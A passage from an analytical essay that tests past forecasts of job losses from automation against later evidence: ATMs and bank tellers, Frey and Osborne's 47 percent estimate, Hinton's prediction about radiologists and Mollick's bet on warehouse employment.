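| Bank branches | 39,000 | 47,000 | 57,000 | 65,000 | 79,000 |

The recovery after 2000 is better evidence for Bessen. Between 2000 and 2007, banks added 142,000 ATMs, while the number of full-time tellers rose from 274,000 to 342,000, according to government survey figures in FRED's *Employed full time*. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, converted part-time jobs to full-time equivalents and found that teller employment had grown 2 percent a year since 2000, faster than the labour force. The machines did not stop banks from hiring tellers. Whether they caused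 the hiring depends on why banks opened so many branches.

### From handling cash to selling

Bessen also argued that the tasks ATMs could not do became more valuable. Machines could not meet all the needs of small businesses, for example, and banks competing for these customers wanted tellers who would get to know them and sell them other services, an approach banks call relationship banking. Tellers' work shifted from handling cash towards introducing customers to credit cards, loans and investments. Finextra, a financial news site, reports a study in which the average number of teller transactions per office fell from 11,700 a month in 1992 to 6,400 in 2013.

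The job did not change as much as this account suggests. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* (2026) still describes the job as processing routine transactions, such as cashing checks and depositing money. Tellers may recommend a loan or a savings product, but they refer interested customers to a colleague. New tellers usually need only a high school diploma and short training. The median pay for tellers in May 2025 was $43,030, compared with $50,980 for all occupations.

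*It's Not Just the ATMs*, a study of two American banks, found that restructuring and new technology raised the earnings of college-educated staff at both banks, but the effects on tellers depended on each bank's strategy.

### Why banks opened more branches

Bessen's figures for urban markets match those in *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008), which covers more than 2,000 local markets. But Hannan and Hanweck counted all employees at a commercial bank's branch, including managers and loan officers, so the fall from 20 to 13 is not a fall in tellers alone. The average had already fallen to about 16 by 1994, so more than half of the decline came before the fastest growth in ATMs.

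Many of the new commercial bank branches replaced those of savings associations, which take deposits and lend mainly for housing. Commercial banks gained some of these branches through takeovers. Between 1988 and 2006, the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent for commercial banks alone, but by only 13 percent for commercial banks and savings associations combined.

Savings associations had about 13 employees per urban branch in 1988 and 12 in 2004. If commercial banks owned 70 of every 100 urban branches in 1988, those 100 branches would have had 1,790 employees. With the growth in branches up to 2006 and the staffing levels of 2004, there would be 113 branches, 100 of them owned by commercial banks, with 1,456 employees. That is a fall of 19 percent, compared with 7 percent on Bessen's figures. The 70 percent share is an assumption, but any plausible share gives a larger fall than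 Bessen's figures do.

Banks also had reasons unrelated to ATMs for opening branches. In 1960, 39 states limited branching within their borders, and 19 of those banned it altogether, according to the USDA's Economic Research Service. States began relaxing these rules in earnest in the early 1980s, and a federal law removed many of the remaining barriers between states in 1994. Hannan and Hanweck estimate that full freedom to branch within a state was associated with about 10 percent more branches in urban markets and 5 percent more in rural ones. In Illinois, which had been unusually restrictive, the number of banking offices grew by 66 percent between 1994 and 2006, compared with 27 percent for commercial banks nationwide.

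Urban markets with 10 percent more people also had 7 percent more branches. At that rate, the 21 percent growth in the US population between 1988 and 2005 would have meant about 14 percent more branches, slightly more than the actual increase. Real incomes also rose by nearly two-thirds. These estimates come from comparing local markets, so they apply only roughly to the whole country, but they leave little growth to attribute to ATMs. They also suggest that something held branch numbers down, perhaps mergers or ATMs themselves, which let customers get cash without going to a branch.

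Bessen's mechanism may still have operated. Hannan and Hanweck found that the number of branches grew most in markets where staff per branch fell most, as we would expect if smaller staffs made new branches affordable. But the same pattern would appear if banks opened branches for other reasons and the new ones, such as supermarket counters, happened to be small. The researchers did not claim to know whether the smaller staffs or the new branches came first, and they had no direct measure of technology.

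*The Decline of Bank Branching* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, 2025) calls deregulation the main driver of change in branch networks before the recent decline. Autor also mentioned deregulation, and warned against treating tellers as a typical case, but Bessen wrote in 2016 that the ATM "may be more a representative example than an exception". The evidence on branches favours Autor. ATMs let banks run each branch with fewer people, but much of the branch growth that protected tellers' jobs would probably have happened without them.

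### Mobile banking and the fall since 2010

The number of bank branches stopped growing around 2010. *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, by Narayanan and his co-authors, reports that it peaked at more than 90,000 and had fallen by roughly 20,000 by 2023. Banks closed more than 4,000 branches in 2020.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 teller jobs in 2025, about 38 percent below Autor's figure for 2010, and projects a further fall of 13 percent, to 294,500, by 2035. It expects banks to need about 26,800 new tellers a year to replace those who retire or change occupation, so banks could make most of the projected cuts without dismissing anyone.

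The Bureau attributes the decline in branches to technology, particularly online services such as depositing a check by photographing it with a phone. Narayanan and his co-authors examined the decline more closely using data on branch openings and closures from 2001 to 2023. A branch is worth more to a bank if customers leave their savings there at below-market interest rates. The researchers could not observe this directly for each branch, so they estimated it from the age, income, education and share ownership of people living nearby.

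In the most recent period, banks closed about 5 percent of branches a year in areas where customers were most sensitive to interest rates, compared with less than 2 percent where customers were less sensitive. The most sensitive customers also tend to adopt mobile banking soonest, and people in their areas visit branches less often, according to phone location data. Banking apps therefore reduce the value of a branch, both by making it easier for customers to move their savings to a bank that pays more and by giving them less reason to come in.

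The study compares branches of the same bank, so it is good evidence about which branches a bank chooses to close but weaker evidence about why the total number of branches fell. Other researchers blame the very low interest rates after the 2008 financial crisis, which reduced banks' profits on deposits, or competition from lenders that are not banks. Low rates can't be the whole explanation, since closures still outnumbered openings in 2023, after rates had risen sharply. Banks in other countries have closed a larger share of their branches, including 85 percent for Dutch banks.

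A May 2026 article in Fortune set this later history against Bank of America's optimism about AI. It cited a writer named Oks, who contrasts the ATM with the iPhone. An ATM took over a task within the branch, but a bank that wanted to sell loans in person still needed a branch and staff. A phone lets customers bank without the branch. When a branch closes, its tellers lose the selling and advising work as well as the cash handling, even if no machine can sell or advise.

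Branch closures, however, account for only about half of the lost jobs. If the number of branches fell by 22 percent and the number of tellers by 38 percent, the average branch must also have lost about a fifth of its tellers, since 0.78 × 0.79 is roughly 0.62. Fewer customer visits may explain some of that loss. The Bureau expects staffing per branch to keep falling as video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several branches and newer ATMs issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes. Machines had been reducing the staff of each branch since at least the 1980s, but banks were no longer opening enough branches to offset those reductions.

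### How the verdict changed with the date

In 2011 President Barack Obama used ATMs as an example of technology that lets businesses operate with fewer workers. The economist Timothy Taylor answered the remark on his blog, Conversable Economist (2015), with Bessen's data, which showed the number of tellers holding steady and even rising slightly.

*Branch Banking Remains Prevalent Despite the Growth of Online and Mobile Banking* (2015), a study by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, also reported "little evidence" that electronic banking had substantially reduced the need for branches. The number of offices was only 4.8 percent below its 2009 peak, and earlier financial crises had also led to temporary declines. An article republished by the Brookings Institution, *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019), still presented tellers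 as workers who had kept their jobs after automation. By then, branch closures had outnumbered openings for nearly a decade.

Employment of bank tellers was broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, but by 2025 it had fallen by about a third. In an August 2026 article for Fortune, the chief economist of the investment company Vanguard still used the earlier stability to argue that fears about AI are exaggerated.

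Obama's remark looked mistaken in 2015 and looks more accurate now, although phones probably reduced the number of tellers more than ATMs did after he made it. The fall forecast in 1973 still looks too large if the forecast was about total employment. A 75 percent fall from the 2010 level would leave about 137,500 tellers, and the Bureau expects more than twice that many in 2035.

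## The 2013 estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk

In 2013 two Oxford University researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, scored almost every American occupation from 0 to 1 on how easily computers could take it over. Bank tellers scored 0.98. Their paper, *The Future of Employment*, concluded that 47 percent of US jobs, or about 65 million, were at high risk. Critics have since treated the number as a failed forecast, although Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not forecasting how many jobs would disappear.

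### From 70 labels to 47 percent

Economists had generally assumed that computers could take over only routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. Frey and Osborne argued that better mobile robots and machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, had removed this limit. In their view, computers could already do almost any task for which there was enough data, with three exceptions: handling objects in cluttered or irregular surroundings, creative work, and work that depends on understanding other people. They considered an occupation safer the more of this work it involved.

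*The Future of Employment* matched occupation descriptions from the O*NET database to official employment figures for 2010, covering 702 occupations with 138 million jobs. It had to leave out 4.6 million jobs in "All Other" categories, which include much new work, and its method could not cover occupations that did not yet exist.

Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They read each job's description and labelled it 1 if the best equipment of the day could do every task in the job, given enough data, and 0 if not. They labelled 37 as automatable, including cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals and accountants, and 33 as not automatable, including physicians, clergy, plumbers and waiters.

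To score the other 632 occupations, they used nine O*NET ratings of the work that computers find hard.

| Kind of work | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; working in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; knowledge of fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

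Most of the ratings measure how much of an ability a job requires. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is near the bottom of the scale, packing oranges quickly is in the middle and open-heart surgery is near the top.

Frey and Osborne fitted a statistical classifier to the 70 labelled occupations to learn which combinations of ratings went with a label of 1. For any occupation, the classifier turns the nine ratings into a single number, *f*, and converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

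score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

An *f* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and an *f* of 2.75 gives about 0.94. Their classifier, a Gaussian process, gives similar scores to occupations with similar ratings. An occupation unlike any of the 70 gets a score close to 0.5. A middling score can therefore mean either that a job is moderately hard to automate or that the labels provided little information about it.

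As a check, Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and used it to predict the labels of the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it scored the first higher about 89 percent of the time. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but the experts could have been consistently wrong. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody could know whether an occupation was automatable until someone had automated it.

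The experts labelled waiters 0, for not automatable, but waiters' ratings resembled those of occupations labelled 1, for automatable, so the classifier gave them a 0.94 probability of automation. Accountants, whom the experts had labelled 1, got the same score. Frey and Osborne regarded the hand labels as fallible and used the classifier's scores instead, so all US waiters counted towards the 47 percent. Waiters held about 1.6 percent of US jobs in 2019.

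The classifier also reversed seven of the 37 "automatable" labels, giving scores below 0.7 to occupations that included surveyors and drivers of light trucks. Some scores are odd. Barbers scored 0.80, while hairdressers, whom the experts had labelled not automatable, scored 0.11.

The last step divided the occupations into three groups. Those scoring above 0.7 were high risk and had 47 percent of jobs, those below 0.3 were low risk and had 33 percent, and the rest had 19 percent. The 47 percent is the share of jobs in high-scoring occupations, not the chance that a particular worker will be replaced. It also depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.65 would have added maids, who scored 0.69, and janitors, who scored 0.66. Together these two occupations had 3.8 million jobs in 2019, or 2.4 percent of the total.

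Frey and Osborne described the high-risk jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which means by between 2023 and 2033. They considered only jobs that existed in 2010 and only whether machines could replace people in them. They did not allow for wages, the cost of machines, regulation or public resistance, all of which affect whether employers automate, and they wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated".

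### Scoring tasks instead of occupations

Other researchers soon applied the American scores to the mix of occupations in other countries. They estimated that about 35 percent of jobs in Finland and 59 percent in Germany were at risk. They assumed that an occupation involves the same work everywhere, and that everyone in it does the same tasks.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) dropped that assumption in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, a study commissioned by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They started from Frey and Osborne's scores but estimated the risk to each worker's job from the tasks that the worker reported in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. They found that 9 percent of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries.

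Two years later, Nedelkoska and Quintini used the same survey for 32 countries in *Automation, skills use and training*. They also built on the 2013 expert judgements but tried to stay closer to the original method by measuring the same three kinds of difficult work. Quintini said in a 2019 talk that they used the survey's Canadian sample because its occupation codes were more detailed. They estimated that 14 percent of jobs, or more than 66 million, were above the 0.7 cut-off, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018).

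| Estimate | What the researchers scored | High-risk share, United States | High-risk share, average of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Occupations | 47% | – |
| Arntz and colleagues | Individual workers' jobs | 9% | 9% |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | Individual workers' jobs | 10% | 14% |

The American figure in the last row comes from a later OECD account by Raphaela Hyee.

The number falls so far because people in the same occupation do different work, and because only jobs scoring above 0.7 count as high risk. Suppose an occupation has 100 bookkeepers and a score of 0.9. Frey and Osborne would count all 100 jobs as high risk. But suppose a survey finds that 10 of the bookkeepers only enter figures, so their jobs score 0.9, while the other 90 also advise clients, so theirs score 0.6. The average score falls only from 0.9 to 0.63, but the number of high-risk jobs falls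 from 100 to 10.

Arntz and her co-authors found that even in occupations Frey and Osborne considered high risk, workers did at least some tasks that are hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face.

The lower estimates rely on the same expert judgements from 2013, so they are not independent evidence about what machines can do. If those judgements were too optimistic or too pessimistic about the technology, all three estimates share the error.

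A job also isn't safe just because part of it is hard to automate. If the 90 bookkeepers spend a third of their time advising clients, their employer could automate the rest, have 30 people do all the advising and dismiss the other 60. Banks did something similar when cash machines let them run each branch with fewer tellers. Scoring individual jobs avoids the assumption that everyone in an occupation does the same work, but it assumes that employers won't change each worker's mix of tasks.

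Arntz and colleagues did not present their 9 percent estimate as a forecast of job losses either. They pointed out that firms adopt new technology slowly, that workers can switch to other tasks, and that new technology also creates jobs, at the firms that make it and at those that become more competitive by using it.

### What happened to the high-risk occupations

Two OECD researchers, Georgieff and Milanez, checked whether the occupations that Nedelkoska and Quintini had considered at high risk of automation went on to lose jobs. They followed 38 broad occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, and the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) summarises the results. Employment grew by an average of 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations and 18 percent in the safer half. If the two halves had started with equal employment, the riskier half's share would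 have fallen from 50 to about 47 percent.

Few occupations shrank. The largest fall was 13.5 percent, among miscellaneous clerical support workers, and the number of printing, handicraft, metal and machinery workers also fell. But food preparation assistants, who had the highest risk, were the second-fastest-growing occupation, behind computing professionals.

Total employment grew in every country, by 8.4 percent on average. Countries with a larger share of jobs at high risk of automation did not have slower employment growth, although that share had ranged from 6.5 percent in Norway to 34.6 percent in Slovakia. The OECD suggests that automation may have raised productivity, lowered prices and so increased demand, but it did not test this directly. Most of the countries were also recovering from the financial crisis.

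People with little education were the most exposed. In 2012, 74 percent of them worked in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 13 percent of highly educated workers. Their employment rate nevertheless kept pace with that of other groups, largely because there were fewer of them. Their share of the working-age population fell by 4 percentage points as older people retired and younger ones stayed in education longer.

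The gap between 6 and 18 percent is good evidence that the scores identified occupations with weaker prospects. It is weaker evidence that automation was the cause, because trade and older office software also affected factory and clerical work.

In a 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel examined 27 occupations that four well-known works on automation, including Frey and Osborne's, had used as examples of jobs under threat. These occupations accounted for about a fifth of American jobs, and their employment grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, slightly more than the 6.6 percent for all occupations.

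Handel separated the effects of AI and new robots from those of older technology as far as he could. In ten occupations that earlier computers had not much affected, such as truck drivers and cleaners, employment grew by 13.9 percent. In the other 17, which software and the internet had already changed, it grew by 2.7 percent. If AI and robots had been causing new job losses, the first group should have done badly.

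Comparing Frey and Osborne's scores with Handel's employment figures gives a rough test of the scores, though Handel did not use them himself. The table shows some of the occupations.

| Occupation | Score | Jobs in 2008 | Jobs in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 342,000 | 168,000 | −51% |
| Tax preparers | 0.99 | 96,000 | 87,000 | −10% |
| Loan officers | 0.98 | 328,000 | 316,000 | −4% |
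| Cashiers | 0.97 | 3,550,000 | 3,649,000 | +3% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 0.94 | 302,000 | 343,000 | +14% |
| Fast food and counter workers | 0.92–0.96 | 3,227,000 | 4,184,000 | +30% |
| Retail salespersons | 0.92 | 4,489,000 | 4,511,000 | 0% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | 1,798,000 | 1,959,000 | +9% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 2,252,000 | 2,973,000 | +32% |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | 427,000 | 250,000 | −41% |
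| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 51,000 | 76,000 | +49% |
| Reporters and news analysts | 0.07–0.11 | 69,000 | 50,000 | −28% |
| Lawyers | 0.04 | 759,000 | 824,000 | +9% |

Fourteen of Handel's 27 occupations scored above 0.7. Together they had about 20 million jobs in 2008 and grew by about 9 percent over the decade, faster than average. But nearly nine-tenths of that growth was in two of them, fast food workers and the labourers who move freight and stock. The other twelve grew by only 1.3 percent in total. So most of these high-risk occupations fell behind the rest of the economy, though very few shrank much. The comparison is rough because the 27 were chosen as striking examples and half of the decade came before the scores existed.

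Where employment did fall sharply, automation was not always the main reason. The Bureau's researchers attributed most of the fall in telemarketing to "do not call" registries and caller ID, and most of the projected decline in computer programmers to companies moving the work abroad.

These comparisons stop in 2018 and 2019, before the earliest date in Frey and Osborne's range. Later official figures are worse for some high-scoring occupations. By 2025 the number of bank tellers was more than a third below its 2010 level, and retail sales jobs fell by about a tenth in the decade to 2023. Frey and Osborne scored retail salespersons at 0.92 and cashiers at 0.97, so they were right that these occupations were vulnerable. But they had asked whether equipment could do all of a worker's tasks, and much of the decline probably happened because mobile banking and online shopping reduced the number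 of customers who came to the counter.

### Technical potential or forecast

Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper already addresses such tests, because it estimated what machines could do and left open what employers would do. By that standard, growing employment in fast food doesn't contradict their estimate. Handel recounts that a San Francisco company demonstrated a machine in 2012 that reportedly made 350 hamburgers an hour without human help, yet American restaurants kept hiring. To show that the estimate of technical potential was wrong, someone would have to try the machines on the tasks.

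This is a fair answer to anyone who treats 47 percent as a forecast of net job loss, as Handel did when he described it as a forecast that the total number of jobs would fall by 47 percent over 20 years. The United States had about 143 million jobs in 2010, so such a fall would leave 76 million in 2030. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2022–32* projects 169.1 million in 2032. Frey and Osborne did not predict such a fall, and they did not count the jobs that would be created.

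Their answer is less convincing given what they wrote elsewhere. In the introduction they said they would argue that "legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated". Later they suggested reading the scores as a rough timeline, with high-scoring occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". They expected a first wave to replace most workers in transport and logistics, along with the bulk of office support staff, before the difficulty of perceiving and handling irregular objects slowed automation. These are predictions about what would happen to jobs, not just estimates of what could technically be automated.

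The prediction about truck driving was at least too early. The number of heavy truck drivers grew in the decade to 2018, and the Bureau projected a further small increase between 2019 and 2029. The forecast's "decade or two" ends in 2033, so it is too soon to say that the whole first wave failed to arrive, though it would have to arrive very quickly.

The public mostly heard the number without the conditions. Arntz and colleagues wrote that the estimate had "clearly stoked fears" of technological unemployment, and according to Handel, this and similar claims led to congressional hearings and government reports. Frey and Osborne bear some of the responsibility, because most people who hear that a job is "at risk" will think of someone losing it. But they did not predict how many jobs would be lost by a stated date, so it is a mistake to cite the 47 percent as a forecast that overshot. Their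 more specific claims about trucks and offices are a better test of their foresight.

### What the scores got right

The scores were good at picking out occupations in steep decline. Handel lists 30 occupations with especially heavy job losses between 1999 and 2018, among them typists, file clerks, data entry keyers and sewing machine operators. Together, the 30 occupations lost 61 percent of their jobs. Frey and Osborne had scored 29 of them above 0.7; the exception was computer programmers. About 320 of the 702 occupations scored that high, so 30 chosen at random would have included about 14 with scores above 0.7.

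This is less impressive as a prediction than it looks, because most of the period was over by 2013 and the experts who labelled data entry keyers as automatable presumably knew that the job was already disappearing. Handel attributes most of the losses to established technologies such as personal computers, whose effects took decades to work through, and says trade and offshoring may also have contributed. The scores seem to reflect which occupations were already declining as much as which ones new machines would threaten.

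The scores were also far better at predicting which occupations would shrink than how many would. Only 81 occupations lost more than 45 percent of their jobs between 1999 and 2018, and those losses equaled 3.8 percent of all jobs in 1999. Almost all of these occupations had high scores, but most occupations with high scores did not shrink that much.

Frey and Osborne may have been least reliable about the occupations they considered safe. They thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative work in the next few decades, and gave low scores to writers (0.04), mathematicians (0.05) and graphic designers (0.08). They were inconsistent about programming, suggesting in the text that software engineers' work might soon be largely computerisable, while their classifier gave applications developers a score of 0.04. Language models can now do much of the writing and programming that their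 method treated as difficult, and newer measures of exposure to these models rank many of the same occupations near the top. A low score in 2013 is therefore little reassurance about AI, though the high scores were a fair guide to which occupations would grow slowly in the following years.

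## Two predictions from 2016, on radiologists and warehouse workers

Two predictions from 2016 are easier to check than Frey and Osborne's estimate because both had a ten-year limit that has now passed. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said AI would soon outperform radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, bet that robots would halve employment in American warehouses. The United States now has about 10 percent more radiologists than in 2016 and about twice as many warehouse workers.

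### Hinton's advice

Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The podcast Data Skeptic called this "a pretty serious prediction" even with the longer limit.

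The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that none of the other AI researchers on stage objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from the advice Hinton gave. Hinton predicted what software would be able to do, not how many radiologists would lose their jobs. But his advice makes sense only if hospitals were about to need far fewer of them. Radiologists often train for five or six years after medical school, so those who began in 2016 were due to qualify around Hinton's earlier date.

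Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports the economist Christoph Herpfer's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10 percent in ten years. That growth roughly matched the population's. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, there were 11.1 radiologists per 100,000 people in 2010 and 11.5 in 2025.

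American hospitals also ignored the advice about training. They offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. If they had stopped training radiologists in 2016, the country would now lack about five years' worth of new ones. At roughly 1,000 a year, that is about one in eight of the present workforce, and the specialty already has a shortage.

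Works in Progress puts radiologists' average income at $520,000 in 2025, 48 percent more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over those years, so the real increase was closer to 10 percent. A survey by Medscape, a medical news site, gives a higher average of $571,000 for 2025.

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most scans together. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as saying that AI will make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient".

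Hinton was partly right about what software could do with images. In 2017, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and later products have outperformed radiologists in tests on many other diseases. But he was wrong to conclude that hospitals should stop training radiologists.

### Why image-reading software did not replace radiologists

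Besides reading scans, radiologists supervise examinations, advise other doctors and teach, and some carry out procedures. Works in Progress cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. A reader commented on the article that the study had counted meals and personal time as working time, and that not every radiologist teaches or does procedures. The objection is fair. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who now runs an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, which must have left little time for other work.

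Even if radiologists spend 36 percent of their time reading scans, software that halved that time would let 82 radiologists do the work of 100. Herpfer argues that doctors spend the time saved on their other tasks. That is true only if hospitals want more of those tasks done and will pay for them.

In practice the software has saved much less time than that, partly because most of the models that Works in Progress describes look for only one finding in one type of image. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. About 60 percent of models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans.

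The models also perform worse outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points, because hospitals use different scanners and record data differently. Developers tend to train the models on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, which are also the easiest for doctors. One radiologist described a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding. In 2024, 38 percent of the models whose developers reported the number of test sites had been tested at only one hospital.

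Radiologists had already used software to help them read scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved software for detecting breast cancer on mammograms in 1998, after trials in which doctors did better with it. Medicare, the government health insurance programme for older people, began paying $7 extra for each mammogram read with the software, and by 2010 doctors were using it for about three-quarters of mammograms. Researchers looked at 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics. The clinics that had adopted the software did 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer.

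One reason may be that doctors relied on the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group found 68 percent in the same films without prompts. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film with no prompt was clear. Medicare stopped paying extra for the use of the software in 2018.

Better models could solve many of these problems, but a hospital would still have legal and financial reasons to keep a doctor in charge. The FDA applies a much stricter standard to software that works without a doctor. The developer has to show that the software will reject any image it can't read reliably. IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, met the standard, but only for sharp photographs of adults not already diagnosed with such damage.

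Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Malpractice insurers are also wary, because a fault in one program could harm patients in many hospitals at once. Some policies exclude any diagnosis that a doctor has not reviewed. The maker of IDx-DR addressed this concern by promising to cover clinics for the software's errors if they followed the instructions on its label.

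Meanwhile doctors have been ordering more scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a finding in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* that caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. An ageing population and wider health insurance are more likely causes than AI, which he suggests contributed by making scans faster and cheaper. AI probably didn't contribute much, because only 48 percent of radiologists were using any in 2024 and few hospitals reported great success with it.

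Better evidence that technology can increase demand for scans comes from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. In the United States, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, although visits to doctors did not rise in proportion. Results took a day and a half instead of three days, so doctors had more reason to order a scan. Scanners also improved during those years, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from going digital.

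AI has not yet had a comparable test. Demand for scans grew over the past decade while AI software did little of the work, so that growth does not show whether demand would keep up if the software did most of it.

### Signs of change in 2026

The argument over AI in radiology has begun to shift from what the software can do to what the rules should allow. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that they "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion article in AuntMinnie, quotes him and describes hospital leaders who believe AI could already take over large parts of radiology if regulators let it, and who cite lower costs and better results in breast screening. The article disagrees, arguing that AI is not ready to do this on a large scale and that patients would bear the risk. Hospital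 executives have an interest in cutting costs and radiologists in keeping their jobs, so both sides' claims need testing in ordinary hospitals.

Hiring has not fallen. In May 2026, 7,469 radiologist posts were advertised, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells radiology software, reports that hospitals offered 1,241 training places in 2026, about 30 more than in 2025. The share they filled fell from 98.4 to 97.6 percent, but the number of new trainees still rose by about 20 because there were more places.

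### Mollick's bet on warehouses

Mollick made his bet with the economist Rob Seamans. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he bet that robots would take half of the jobs in the US warehousing and storage industry within ten years. Mollick expected employment to fall to 450,000, which implies that it was about 900,000 at the time. That would have been close to the 409,000 jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in the industry in January 1990.

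Instead, employment doubled. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 1,836,400 in November 2026, about four times Mollick's figure. Unlike Hinton, Mollick had specified a quantity to measure, a number and a date, and his forecast was clearly too low.

The growth had stopped well before the ten years were up. Warehouse workers worked 3.69 billion hours in 2022 and 3.64 billion in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Transportation and Warehousing*. The bureau's *All Employees, Warehousing and Storage* shows 55,000 fewer jobs in January 2026 than a year earlier, a fall of about 3 percent. These figures don't show whether robots, weaker demand or something else was responsible.

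### Online shopping and the extra work

The usual explanation for the growth is online shopping, which requires paid warehouse workers to pick out goods that customers in a shop would collect themselves. According to GlobeSt, a property news site, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argues that e-commerce moved work from shops to warehouses and delivery. Shop sales jobs declined over the same period, which fits this account.

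But the number of warehouse jobs doesn't measure how much work robots took over. Suppose robots had halved the labour needed for each parcel while the number of parcels quadrupled. An industry with 900,000 jobs would still have grown to 1.8 million, and Mollick's only error would have been about demand.

Productivity figures are a better test, and they suggest this did not happen. ITIF (2023) reported that since 2015 the industry's output had grown by 39 percent, while output per hour had fallen by 35 percent and hours worked had risen by 170 percent. These figures don't quite fit together, because the changes in output and productivity imply that hours rose by about 114 percent. Either way, hours more than doubled, and growth in output explains less than half of the increase. The rest came from the fall in output per hour, which is the opposite of what widespread automation should cause.

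Online shopping may explain that as well. Sending a full pallet to a shop takes far less handling per item than packing single orders for households. WHYY's *‘Don’t think a robot could do this’* describes a worker who folds tissue paper into a special box, arranges cosmetics on top and sticks on the label. If the official measure of output does not fully count this extra service, warehouses will look less productive than they are. Some robots may therefore have saved labour without raising the industry's average productivity as measured.

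### How many robots warehouses installed

Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had installed its millionth robot. That figure is worldwide and covers only one company, so it can't be compared directly with American employment, but Mollick was right to expect large numbers of machines.

Robots spread slowly elsewhere. ITIF's *Why Policymakers Should Support Robotic Automation to Solve the Productivity Crunch* (2023) attributes this to their cost and the difficulty of fitting them into existing buildings. Alex Economos, who manages the warehouse where the cosmetics are packed, told WHYY that robots make more sense for an Amazon site of a million square feet than for a small or medium-sized one like his. He also doubted they were skilful enough for the work.

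Cost is still a barrier. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings, and lists warehouse work among the most exposed. But robots can compete with people on cost in only 0.3 percent of all job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. These figures cover the whole economy, however, and a very large warehouse that runs day and night can spread a robot's cost over far more work than most employers can.

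Amazon's robotics chief, Tye Brady, insisted in an interview with Fortune (2025) that a warehouse with 1,000 workers would not need fewer as robots took on more work, because it would handle more orders and people would still have to deal with the exceptions. But Fortune (2026) mentions reports that the company plans to replace more than half a million jobs with robots. In its 2020 final report, the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future described a "tug of war" in which e-commerce was adding jobs faster than automation removed them. It expected automation to start reducing the total in eight to ten years, so Mollick may turn out to have been right that jobs would decline, but too early.

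### Different mistakes

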